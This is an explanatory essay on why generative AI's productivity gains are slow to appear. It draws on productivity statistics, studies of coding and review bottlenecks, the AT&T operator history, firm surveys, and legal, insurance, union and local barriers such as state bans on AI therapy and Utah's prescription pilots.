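Whether AI brings a large payoff depends on what kind of invention it is. Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, asked in a 2025 paper whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. A light bulb raises productivity while people are buying it, and the growth stops once everyone has one. The dynamo, which generates electric current, was a general-purpose technology that led to further inventions. A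 microscope makes research more productive, so it can raise growth for as long as people do research.

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the journal version of the paper by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. For the dynamo, it cites the spread of AI among firms, new products built on AI, such as coding agents, and falling costs. A dollar spent on a graphics chip bought nearly sixty times as much computing in 2024 as in 2007. This case is fairly strong, but the evidence for the microscope is weaker. Patents related to AI rose by half, but the rise began in 2018, well before ChatGPT, and such patents reflect research on AI more than research done with it. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI on calls with investors in connection with research, which shows interest,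 not results. OpenAI's later figures on how many research tasks its agents complete are more direct evidence, though they come from one company whose main business is AI.

Baily and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Engineers had the transistor and the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came about fifty years later. (Counting from that date, like counting from Edison's first sales, gives the longest possible delay.) They also suspect that the gains from earlier kinds of machine learning are fading. If so, generative AI must replace those gains before it can raise growth above its recent rate.

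### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, but no faster than its postwar average. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026). Growth averaged 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

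Productivity growth was stronger in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3%. Over the whole year to the third quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so growth in the previous three quarters averaged only about 1.6% a year.

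Productivity growth in a single quarter is poor evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then cut it to 1.8% three weeks later because output had grown less than first estimated (Haver Analytics, *Productivity Growth*, 2026). The estimate for the whole of 2025 fell to 2.1% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). In February 2026, Brynjolfsson had estimated growth for the year at about 2.7% and argued that hidden investment in AI was starting to pay off (Wells, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, 2026). The revision weakens the 2025 evidence for his argument.

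Output per hour can also rise just because workers have more equipment, and total factor productivity adjusts for this. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, shows output per hour growing faster than total factor productivity in recent years. It uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the economy was in a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. When Abdelrahman and Foerster ran the model as if the data ended in 1997, the results were similarly unclear, although the surge of the 1990s was by then well under way.

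AI's part in the recent gains is uncertain. Syverson notes that the acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when spending on AI was still tiny relative to the economy. AI therefore cannot be the only cause, though it may have taken over from others since. Syverson also compared the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth with the share of its firms that used AI in 2025. Industries that used more AI tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, which sped up a lot with little AI, more than doubles the correlation. Syverson rightly treats this result as risky, since there are so few industries that leaving out one can decide the result.

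The totals also don't show the dip that the J-curve predicts. Hidden investment in AI may still be too small to matter nationally, or other gains may have offset its effect. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) points out that for two years businesses have raised output while hours worked have barely grown. If many employees had been spending their time redesigning work, it would have been hard for businesses to raise output at all.

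### What would refute the J-curve

The J-curve theory makes claims about firms' spending and later results that could turn out false, but national productivity figures alone cannot refute it. Critics object that it can explain any such figure, by attributing low productivity to investment and high productivity to that investment paying off. Syverson gives them grounds for this objection by writing that even persistently slow growth during wide adoption would not show that AI has no effect.

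Hidden investment uses people's time, which limits how much growth it can hide. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for five years, firms would have to shift roughly another 1% of their total effort into redesign and training every year. By the fifth year, this would take about 5% of all effort, or two hours of the average worker's forty-hour week. A survey of how employees spend their time could detect that much. If it found only ten minutes, the J-curve could explain less than half a percentage point of the total shortfall over the five years.

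The same reasoning helps interpret Brynjolfsson's estimate, reported by Wells, that firms put $9 or $10 into intangibles for every dollar they spend on technology. The largest technology companies expected to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026. At nine to one, that would mean nearly $6 trillion of hidden investment, close to a fifth of American GDP, and a diversion of work on that scale would be obvious. The ratio may hold for the technology that ordinary firms buy for their own use, but it can't apply to data centers while they are being built.

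The theory also implies that measured productivity will rise faster once hidden investment stops growing quickly. If firms' spending on training, consultants and redesign leveled off and productivity still had not picked up several years later, the spending would probably have built little of value. A fair test would require forecasters to say in advance how many years to wait. That is hard to do, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that official figures still understated software's effects in 2017, decades after firms began buying it.

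Comparisons between firms could settle the question sooner. If the J-curve theory is right, firms that spent heavily on redesign should fall behind similar firms at first and overtake them later. A fair comparison must include firms that closed. McElheran and colleagues found much of this pattern, but only among surviving firms and with an earlier kind of AI. It would cast serious doubt on the theory if the heaviest investors in AI were still no better off than their rivals after five years. So would finding that firms gained just as much from AI without changing anything, because then there would be no hidden investment missing from the statistics. Surveys in which most firms report no gain from AI don't help to distinguish the J-curve from a technology that does little, since we would expect that result in the early years either way.

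### Electric power and other physical complements

AI also needs physical investment, above all in electricity. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, with 13% of global capacity. In 2023 these used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, about 24 terawatt-hours, or as much as 2.2 million homes. Wells reports that demand in such places is straining supplies of power and water, and that AI companies' demand for memory chips has raised the price that phone and car makers pay for them. Unlike intangible capital, power plants and transmission lines are counted as output when they are built, so they cause no dip in measured productivity. But they take years to build, so a shortage of power delays deployment, as it did for factories before utilities could offer cheap power. The shortage is temporary unless governments or neighbors block new supply. Builders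 also have to commit the money before they know how much AI customers will want. Baily and colleagues warn that when investors have misjudged demand on this scale before, the unused capacity has done substantial economic damage.

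## Why organizations are slow to change how they work

Firms that can afford a new technology may still be slow to change how they work. AI can do one task many times faster than a person but add little to a firm's output, because the other tasks take as long as before. Rules about who may see data and who must approve work can also slow change, and managers and staff may resist changes that could lower their standing.

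### Steps that AI does not speed up

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time a team needs to release a new version of its software, and that AI makes coding five times faster. Coding then takes 6% of the original time, and everything else still takes 70%. The total falls to 76%, so the team can release 1 / 0.76, or about 1.32, times as much. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k,

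output gain = 1 / (1 − s + s / k)

Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 43%. If AI sped up 90% of the work fivefold, output would rise to 3.6 times its old level. Once a step is fast, making it faster adds little, so further gains have to come from the other steps.

The formula assumes that people can move to the steps that are now slow. Take a team of ten in which three write code and seven design, test and review it. To get the full 32%, the team needs about one person writing code and nine doing the rest, so two programmers have to change jobs. If they don't, unreviewed code piles up and the team releases no more than before. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, describes a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital has to decide whether radiologists should also supervise the AI model or leave that to a specialist, and it has to rewrite jobs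 either way.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similar programmer in the same week a year earlier, and measured output 21 to 30 weeks after the user adopted the tool. In the table, a commit is a bundle of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's main code, which other programmers usually review first. The last column also includes agents that work unattended, except in the row for releases, which those agents cannot make.

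| Stage | Gain from autocomplete (%) | Gain from supervised agents (%) | Output with all tools (1 = before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | 1.3 |

Programmers with all the tools made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, mostly human. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

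[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the next one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The GitHub data fit a σ of 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. At the stage after that, the gain from unlimited code is 10%.

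The fall from commits to releases is so large that it probably reflects a real bottleneck, but the 30% figure is uncertain. Programmers chose when to adopt AI, and people often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang ran the same comparison on GitHub's paid subscription without AI features. Activity jumped and then returned to normal within weeks, whereas the gains from AI lasted. The effect on releases is harder to estimate. Users of Claude Code, a supervised agent, made 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's supervised agents were close to zero with wide margins of error. Counting releases also misses any increase in what each one contains.

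### Jobs in which every part has to be good

Some work loses most of its value if any one part of it is bad. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks of a job, where the value of the job is the quality of every task multiplied together. The simplest version, which Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through, makes the quality of a task proportional to the time it gets. A worker with skill a and h hours for n tasks then produces

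(a × h / n)^n

If the firm automates k of the tasks at quality θ (a different θ from the one above), the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and output becomes

θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a lawyer's job has ten tasks, and AI does nine of them 95% as well as the lawyer. If the job's value is the product of the quality of each task, automating those nine reduces it by 37%, because 0.95 multiplied by itself nine times is 0.63. But the lawyer can now spend ten times as many hours on the tenth task. In this model that makes the task ten times as good, which more than offsets the loss. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. With this mechanism, automating the nine tasks raises output as long as AI reaches about 77% of the lawyer's quality.

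Few real tasks improve that much with time. If extra hours did nothing for the tenth task, the client's work would be worth 63% as much as before, and the firm would have to weigh that loss against the hours saved. The saving is often worth more than the lost quality for routine work, but it may not be for important work. Suppose a contract costs $100,000 in legal fees, AI would save $90,000 of that, and the contract protects a deal worth $50 million. If AI adds even 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the deal collapses, the expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the saving. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point about lawyers, whose clients pay for certainty. In the same conversation, the economist Phil Trammell concluded that a firm that could automate nine tenths of a job might leave all of it to a person, because AI does the nine tenths slightly worse.

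This delay can end suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the next. Imas adds that the last task is worth the most to automate. If connecting AI to a task costs $10 million, the firm gains little while the employee who does it still has 19 other tasks to do, but gains a lot if that task is the only one left. Few jobs may disappear for years, and then many may disappear in a short time. Trammell noted that keeping a person in a process could eventually become a disadvantage, because once AI does most of the work to a higher standard or much faster than people can, that person would lower the quality or slow the process down.

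The order of the steps matters too, because passing work between a person and a machine takes time. Suppose a job has ten steps of ten minutes each, AI can do five of them, and a person needs eight minutes to hand over and check whatever AI does in one go. If the five steps come one after another, the person saves 42 minutes. If they alternate with steps only a person can do, there are five checks and the person saves ten minutes. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found in data on real work that the steps AI performs tend to come in chains, and that jobs in which the suitable steps are scattered use AI less. The gain can jump when AI can also do the steps in between. In the example with alternating steps, it would rise from ten minutes to 82 once AI could do nine steps in a row.

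### Checking, access and standing

Somebody has to check what AI produces, and checking doesn't automatically get faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's code. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

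Output per developer did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but it took ten months. The order itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with use, reaching twice its old level after nine months. Some of the increase would have happened anyway or had other causes. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, the gain from AI was about 46%. They found little sign that developers had gamed the target. Pull requests got larger, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

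Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company kept up mostly by using less human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The company reverted changes no more often than before, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, but that measure would miss defects that take longer to show up. A firm can clear a bottleneck by checking work less strictly, and may not learn for some time whether that was a mistake.

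AI reviewers only partly solve the problem, because people also have to check the reviews. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), all but 1% of developers had experience with AI review, and 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid. Developers who used AI for review still had trouble with the number of pull requests, though the interviews suggest that this trouble led them to try AI review.

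AI's work is harder to check outside software. Programmers have automatic tests, a record of every change and a way to undo it. *Vibe Excel and the Future of White-Collar Work*, an investor's account of building financial models with AI, says spreadsheets have no good equivalent. A wrong cell can reverse a conclusion, and the effects of an AI's change on the rest of the spreadsheet are hard to trace. AI also needs the firm's internal data and has to follow its house style, which often means custom work for each customer. Purchases need several approvals, and legal and security staff can refuse. Large insurers are trying to drop coverage of damage that AI causes, which makes cautious firms more cautious. Licensing and liability are also external barriers. The account is one person's argument and contains no data on firms, but it lists obstacles that executives also describe.

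Peck (2026) reports in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* that some banks are holding off because they fear hackers, or having to pay when an agent buys something a customer did not want. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company got for it. Brian Elliott, of the workplace consulting firm Charter, told Peck that AI has made writing code faster but has not helped companies work out what to do with it.

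Managers and staff may also have reasons to keep the old process. A manager's pay and influence often depend on how many people report to them, so a manager who automates a department well may end up with a smaller job. One reader of the *Vibe Excel* post objected to calling this empire-building, arguing that companies promote people who have led progressively larger teams, so a manager who protects headcount is following the company's own rules. Staff worry because automating their work requires them to explain how it is really done to the people who might replace them. There is little direct measurement of how much this slows AI. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public names "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth, but companies tend to list many possible risks in such documents.

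### The telephone operators

AT&T took about as long to replace its telephone operators as any firm has taken to automate one job. By the end of the 1880s, inventors had built mechanical switches that could connect calls. AT&T, then the largest company in the United States, began to install them widely only in the late 1910s. In the 1920s, operators made up more than half of its workforce and connected over 60 million calls a day by hand. The company replaced them in just over half of the network between 1920 and 1940 and finished in the 1970s.

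The usual explanations for slow adoption don't fit AT&T, which had plenty of capital, strong central management, a subsidiary that made its equipment and thorough knowledge of the technology. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the difficulty was that switching calls interacted with nearly every other activity of the business, and the company had built its system around the operators who did it. An operator could take a spoken request, deal with a confused caller and note a call that the company had to bill. Mechanical switching required telephones with dials and numbers that a switch could recognize, and AT&T had to find other ways to do the rest of the operators' work. Automation began only after the company had adapted both the switches and its own organization.

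Even then, the switches saved money only in large markets. A machine cost a lot whether it served many callers or few, while a small town could get by with a few operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching spread as the machines improved and the areas they served grew. AT&T took roughly thirty years to start installing the switches and more than fifty more to work down from the biggest cities to the smallest towns.

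The first part is the closer parallel to AI. A firm that wants AI to answer its customers will discover, as AT&T did, that the people who do this now also do things that nobody wrote down. The second part applies less well because a small firm can rent the same AI model as a large one and pay only for what it uses. Still, connecting the model to the firm's own systems is easier to justify for a process that runs a million times a year than for one that runs a hundred times. AT&T was also nearly a monopoly, so no rival could take its customers by automating sooner. The ninety years it took are therefore a poor guide to how long a firm with competitors would take.

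Cities that switched to automatic telephone exchanges had far fewer operators, and their telephone industry employed more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and inspectors. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators through census records. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because offices and services hired more of them. But women who were operators when their city switched were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or not working ten years later. Employees who expect similar losses from a new technology have good reason not to help their employer adopt it.

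### What firms report

In early 2026, nine in ten senior executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, although about 69% of the firms used it. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

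This is good evidence that few firms have had large gains, but weaker evidence that most have had none. An executive would probably not notice if AI saved a quarter of the time on 3% of the firm's working hours, which would raise productivity by less than 1%. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them did not use it at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found productivity gains that varied between industries. Both surveys could be right if the gains are small, or if the larger firms in the second sample are further ahead.

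Well-managed firms adopt AI sooner. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the management scores of 7,525 firms in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. The scores came from a British government survey with 23 questions about how firms set targets, solve problems, and promote and train people. Firms that scored 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 2.5 to 3 percentage points more likely to use AI, after controlling for size, industry, age, region and productivity. Firms that set targets well were more likely to use AI, as were firms that decentralized product development. Management scores were more closely related to the use of AI than to the use of cloud computing, robots or specialized software.

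Coyle and colleagues measured management three years before AI use, so AI cannot have caused the good scores. Something else, such as an ambitious owner, might explain both good management and AI use. Only 8.6% of the firms used AI in their processes in 2023, and half said it did not apply to their business, so the result describes early adopters with early tools. The result is still consistent with McElheran's finding that American factories with structured management were more likely to use AI. If management is the obstacle, cheaper and better models will not remove it quickly, because firms' management changes slowly.

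Consultancies publish many more figures on companies' use of AI, but these deserve less weight. A consultancy earns money when its clients believe they are behind and need help. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that almost every company in the world needs a substantive transformation, and that his firm is getting a lot of business as a result. Consultancies may also survey their own clients or whoever chooses to answer, and they don't always publish how they asked. Most of the gains they report are what managers or staff believe. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarizes a 2025 trial in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but nothing suggests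 that people have become better at judging how much time they save.

### Ways around slow organizations

A company that starts today has no old process to give up, no managers whose teams might shrink and no old software to connect. If such companies can do the same work at a much lower cost, they can take customers from established firms, and AI could spread through an industry even if most of those firms never changed. *Vibe Excel* makes this argument for investment firms, where a small team with AI could match a larger fund that is slow to adopt it. It predicts that this advantage will disappear once large firms catch up.

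Some evidence suggests that age is the obstacle. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, which may partly explain the difference. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms used AI more. Being small does not seem to help in itself. Coyle and colleagues report that in Britain in 2025, 24% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 44% of those with 250 or more.

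New firms also have to find customers, and AI makes that easier for their rivals too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted new apps in four large online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a growing share found almost no users. How fast new firms could replace old ones depends mostly on how fast they win customers. If they start with 1% of an industry's sales and double their share every year, they reach half in under six years. If their share grows by 30% a year, they need about fifteen. New firms have rarely taken over an industry in six years, and they would be slower still where customers want a long track record or a license.

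Established firms may change because they fear losing out. Peck quotes a recruiter who has seen some companies replace 20 to 30% of their senior executives for failing to move to AI, though recruiters, like consultants, profit from such changes. There is little sign so far that firms are losing to rivals that use AI better. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat among S&P 500 companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. An average could hide some firms pulling ahead, but if AI had already given many of them a large advantage, it should have begun to show. Pressure from the top also has limits. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the order to double output did little until people had used the tools for months.

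AI agents might also do some of the reorganizing. In the model of Demirer, Musolff and Yang, a tool that works close to the final product loses less of its effect because fewer stages remain. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while supervised agents also help with commits and pull requests, and adding supervised agents raised the estimated gain in releases from 10% to 30%. Unattended agents can open pull requests, but people still have to make the release. Agents can also help connect AI to a firm's older systems.

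Whether agents can shorten the delay depends partly on why the gains grow over time. If they grow because people learn to use AI, each firm has to go through that learning itself. If they grow because models improve, a supplier can deliver the improvement to every customer at once. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the two, because staff used AI more in the same months as better models came out. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found some evidence that the growth comes from better models. Among people who started using Claude Code in its first weeks, the gain stayed level for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a much stronger model. Among early users of autocomplete, where the underlying model did not change, the gain did not rise.

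Agents cannot remove every obstacle. They can write a connection to a customer database, but somebody with authority has to let them use it, and firms limit access for the same security reasons that make banks hesitate. They can draft a new division of work, but managers have to accept it. The small gain in old projects also suggests that agents were not yet much help with the tangled systems that are most common in established firms. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Repeating that comparison with current agents would be the most useful test of whether old firms still need years to catch up.

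## Laws, licenses, liability and public opposition

Laws, insurers, unions or local residents can prevent a firm from using AI even when it has reorganized its work and deployment would be profitable. Most rules specific to AI are less than two years old, so there is better evidence about whom they cover and how companies get around them than about how much AI use they have prevented.

### Therapy

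Illinois has one of the clearest laws reserving a job for people. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act applies both to companies that sell chatbot therapy and to therapists. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but a client must agree in writing before AI is used on a recorded session. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and the therapist must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

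Therapy sessions therefore take as long as before. If paperwork fills a fifth of the week, a therapist who hands all of it to AI can see at most 25% more clients.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so companies can avoid it by describing their product differently. *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (The Star, 2025) reports that Earkick's website once called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" but now calls it a "chatbot for self care". Meditation apps such as Calm also fall outside the ban, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Ash, an app sold as therapy, instead blocked Illinois users. In a message to them quoted by Fortune (2025), its maker complained of "misguided legislation" that left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The maker has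 an obvious interest in this argument, but people in Illinois can still describe the same troubles to a general chatbot not advertised as a therapist. The law has probably done more to keep AI out of paid treatment than to stop people from confiding in it.

Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). Just under a tenth of Americans live in these states. California has more people than all seven combined, and its governor vetoed an AI psychotherapy bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). The Illinois act has no expiry date, so it will stay in force until the legislature changes it.

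### Prescriptions and permission in stages

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive specific requirements for a trial period when a company in any industry agrees to close monitoring. State and federal laws technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, but according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

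In January 2026 Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

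In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was running, and they argued that each refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused a day later because a doctor was still reviewing every case and the board is only advisory. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

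Early results are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The state plans to measure most of the benefits in later phases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious.

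A second company, Legion Health, must meet numerical targets when its AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must review the first 250 requests before renewal, and agreement with the AI must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after renewal, and agreement must exceed 99% before the company moves to monthly samples. At 50 requests a day, a company could finish both stages in 25 days. But 1,250 cases are too few to rule out rare harms. Even if none led to a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about one in 400, at the usual 95% confidence level.

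Utah has since gone further by approving an AI pilot that issues initial prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month and also with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It has also approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

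Driverless cars show how long such stages can take. In California, a company needs a permit from the motor vehicle department to run cars without a driver and one from the utilities commission to charge passengers. Waymo, Google's sister company, got permission to test without a driver in October 2018 and to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour in August 2023. Arizona had no comparable series of permits, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. The permits delayed Waymo by at most the almost three years between the last two dates, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in and Waymo had chosen to start in Phoenix.

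In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight self-driving cars, each with a specialist behind the wheel, as state law required. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxi services outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers were among the plan's opponents. Waymo could do little except lobby and expand in other states.

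### Errors that insurers will not cover

A business that uses AI may have to pay for harm the AI causes. The law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have said little about who is liable when medical AI makes a mistake, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Businesses normally insure against such risks. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, and the law firm Fenwick notes that ordinary policies might have covered some AI errors by implication.

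In January 2026 a unit of the data firm Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm connected with generative AI. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure" and increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and reports that state-licensed insurers offer no product to replace the lost cover.

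Besides the lack of past claims, insurers have to worry that one AI failure could cause many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If they all use the same model, and it has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. Few insurers could survive that loss, so they would need to charge a much higher premium or set a low limit on what they pay.

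There is little sign yet of large claims against ordinary users of AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that only use AI barely appear. Many insurers have also not changed their policies. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard, so a firm can look for an insurer that has not added an AI exclusion. Other firms buy special cover. Doctronic, for example, says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the exclusions could hold AI back and proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance. This is plausible, but nobody has yet counted the projects that firms dropped for lack of cover. The effect is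 probably strongest where a single error is expensive and the buyer is small.

### Dockworkers and data centers

The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and the employers at container ports on the American East and Gulf coasts bans fully automated equipment. The union struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and its members ratified the contract in February 2025. It runs until September 2030, and the previous contract, from 2018, had a similar ban, so the restriction will have lasted at least twelve years. Employers may bring in partly automated cranes, but they have to negotiate staffing with the union.

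The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008 in return for better benefits, and several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach now use driverless equipment. The ban at the eastern ports may limit their productivity less than it seems, though. The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than others. Union contracts also can't restrict employers without unions. About 10% of American employees belong to a union. In the private sector the share is about 6%, and few of the office jobs most exposed to AI are unionized.

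Opposition to data centers affects the supply of computing, and so the price of AI everywhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center complex, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The vote bound only the city, which the developer needed mainly for water, so the developer kept the site under the surrounding county's rules and changed the cooling system to use less water. In December state regulators approved the project's power supply.

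Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, estimated that local opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals are probably a poor measure of lost computing capacity, because a company that loses one site often builds at another. Opposition would matter more if it spread to most places with spare power, which are much scarcer than places with spare land.

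### Opinion, lawsuits and delayed releases

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The wording of the questions limits what these results can predict. Someone who is somewhat concerned about survival may still use a chatbot every day, and neither question is about whether AI should read a scan or draft a contract.

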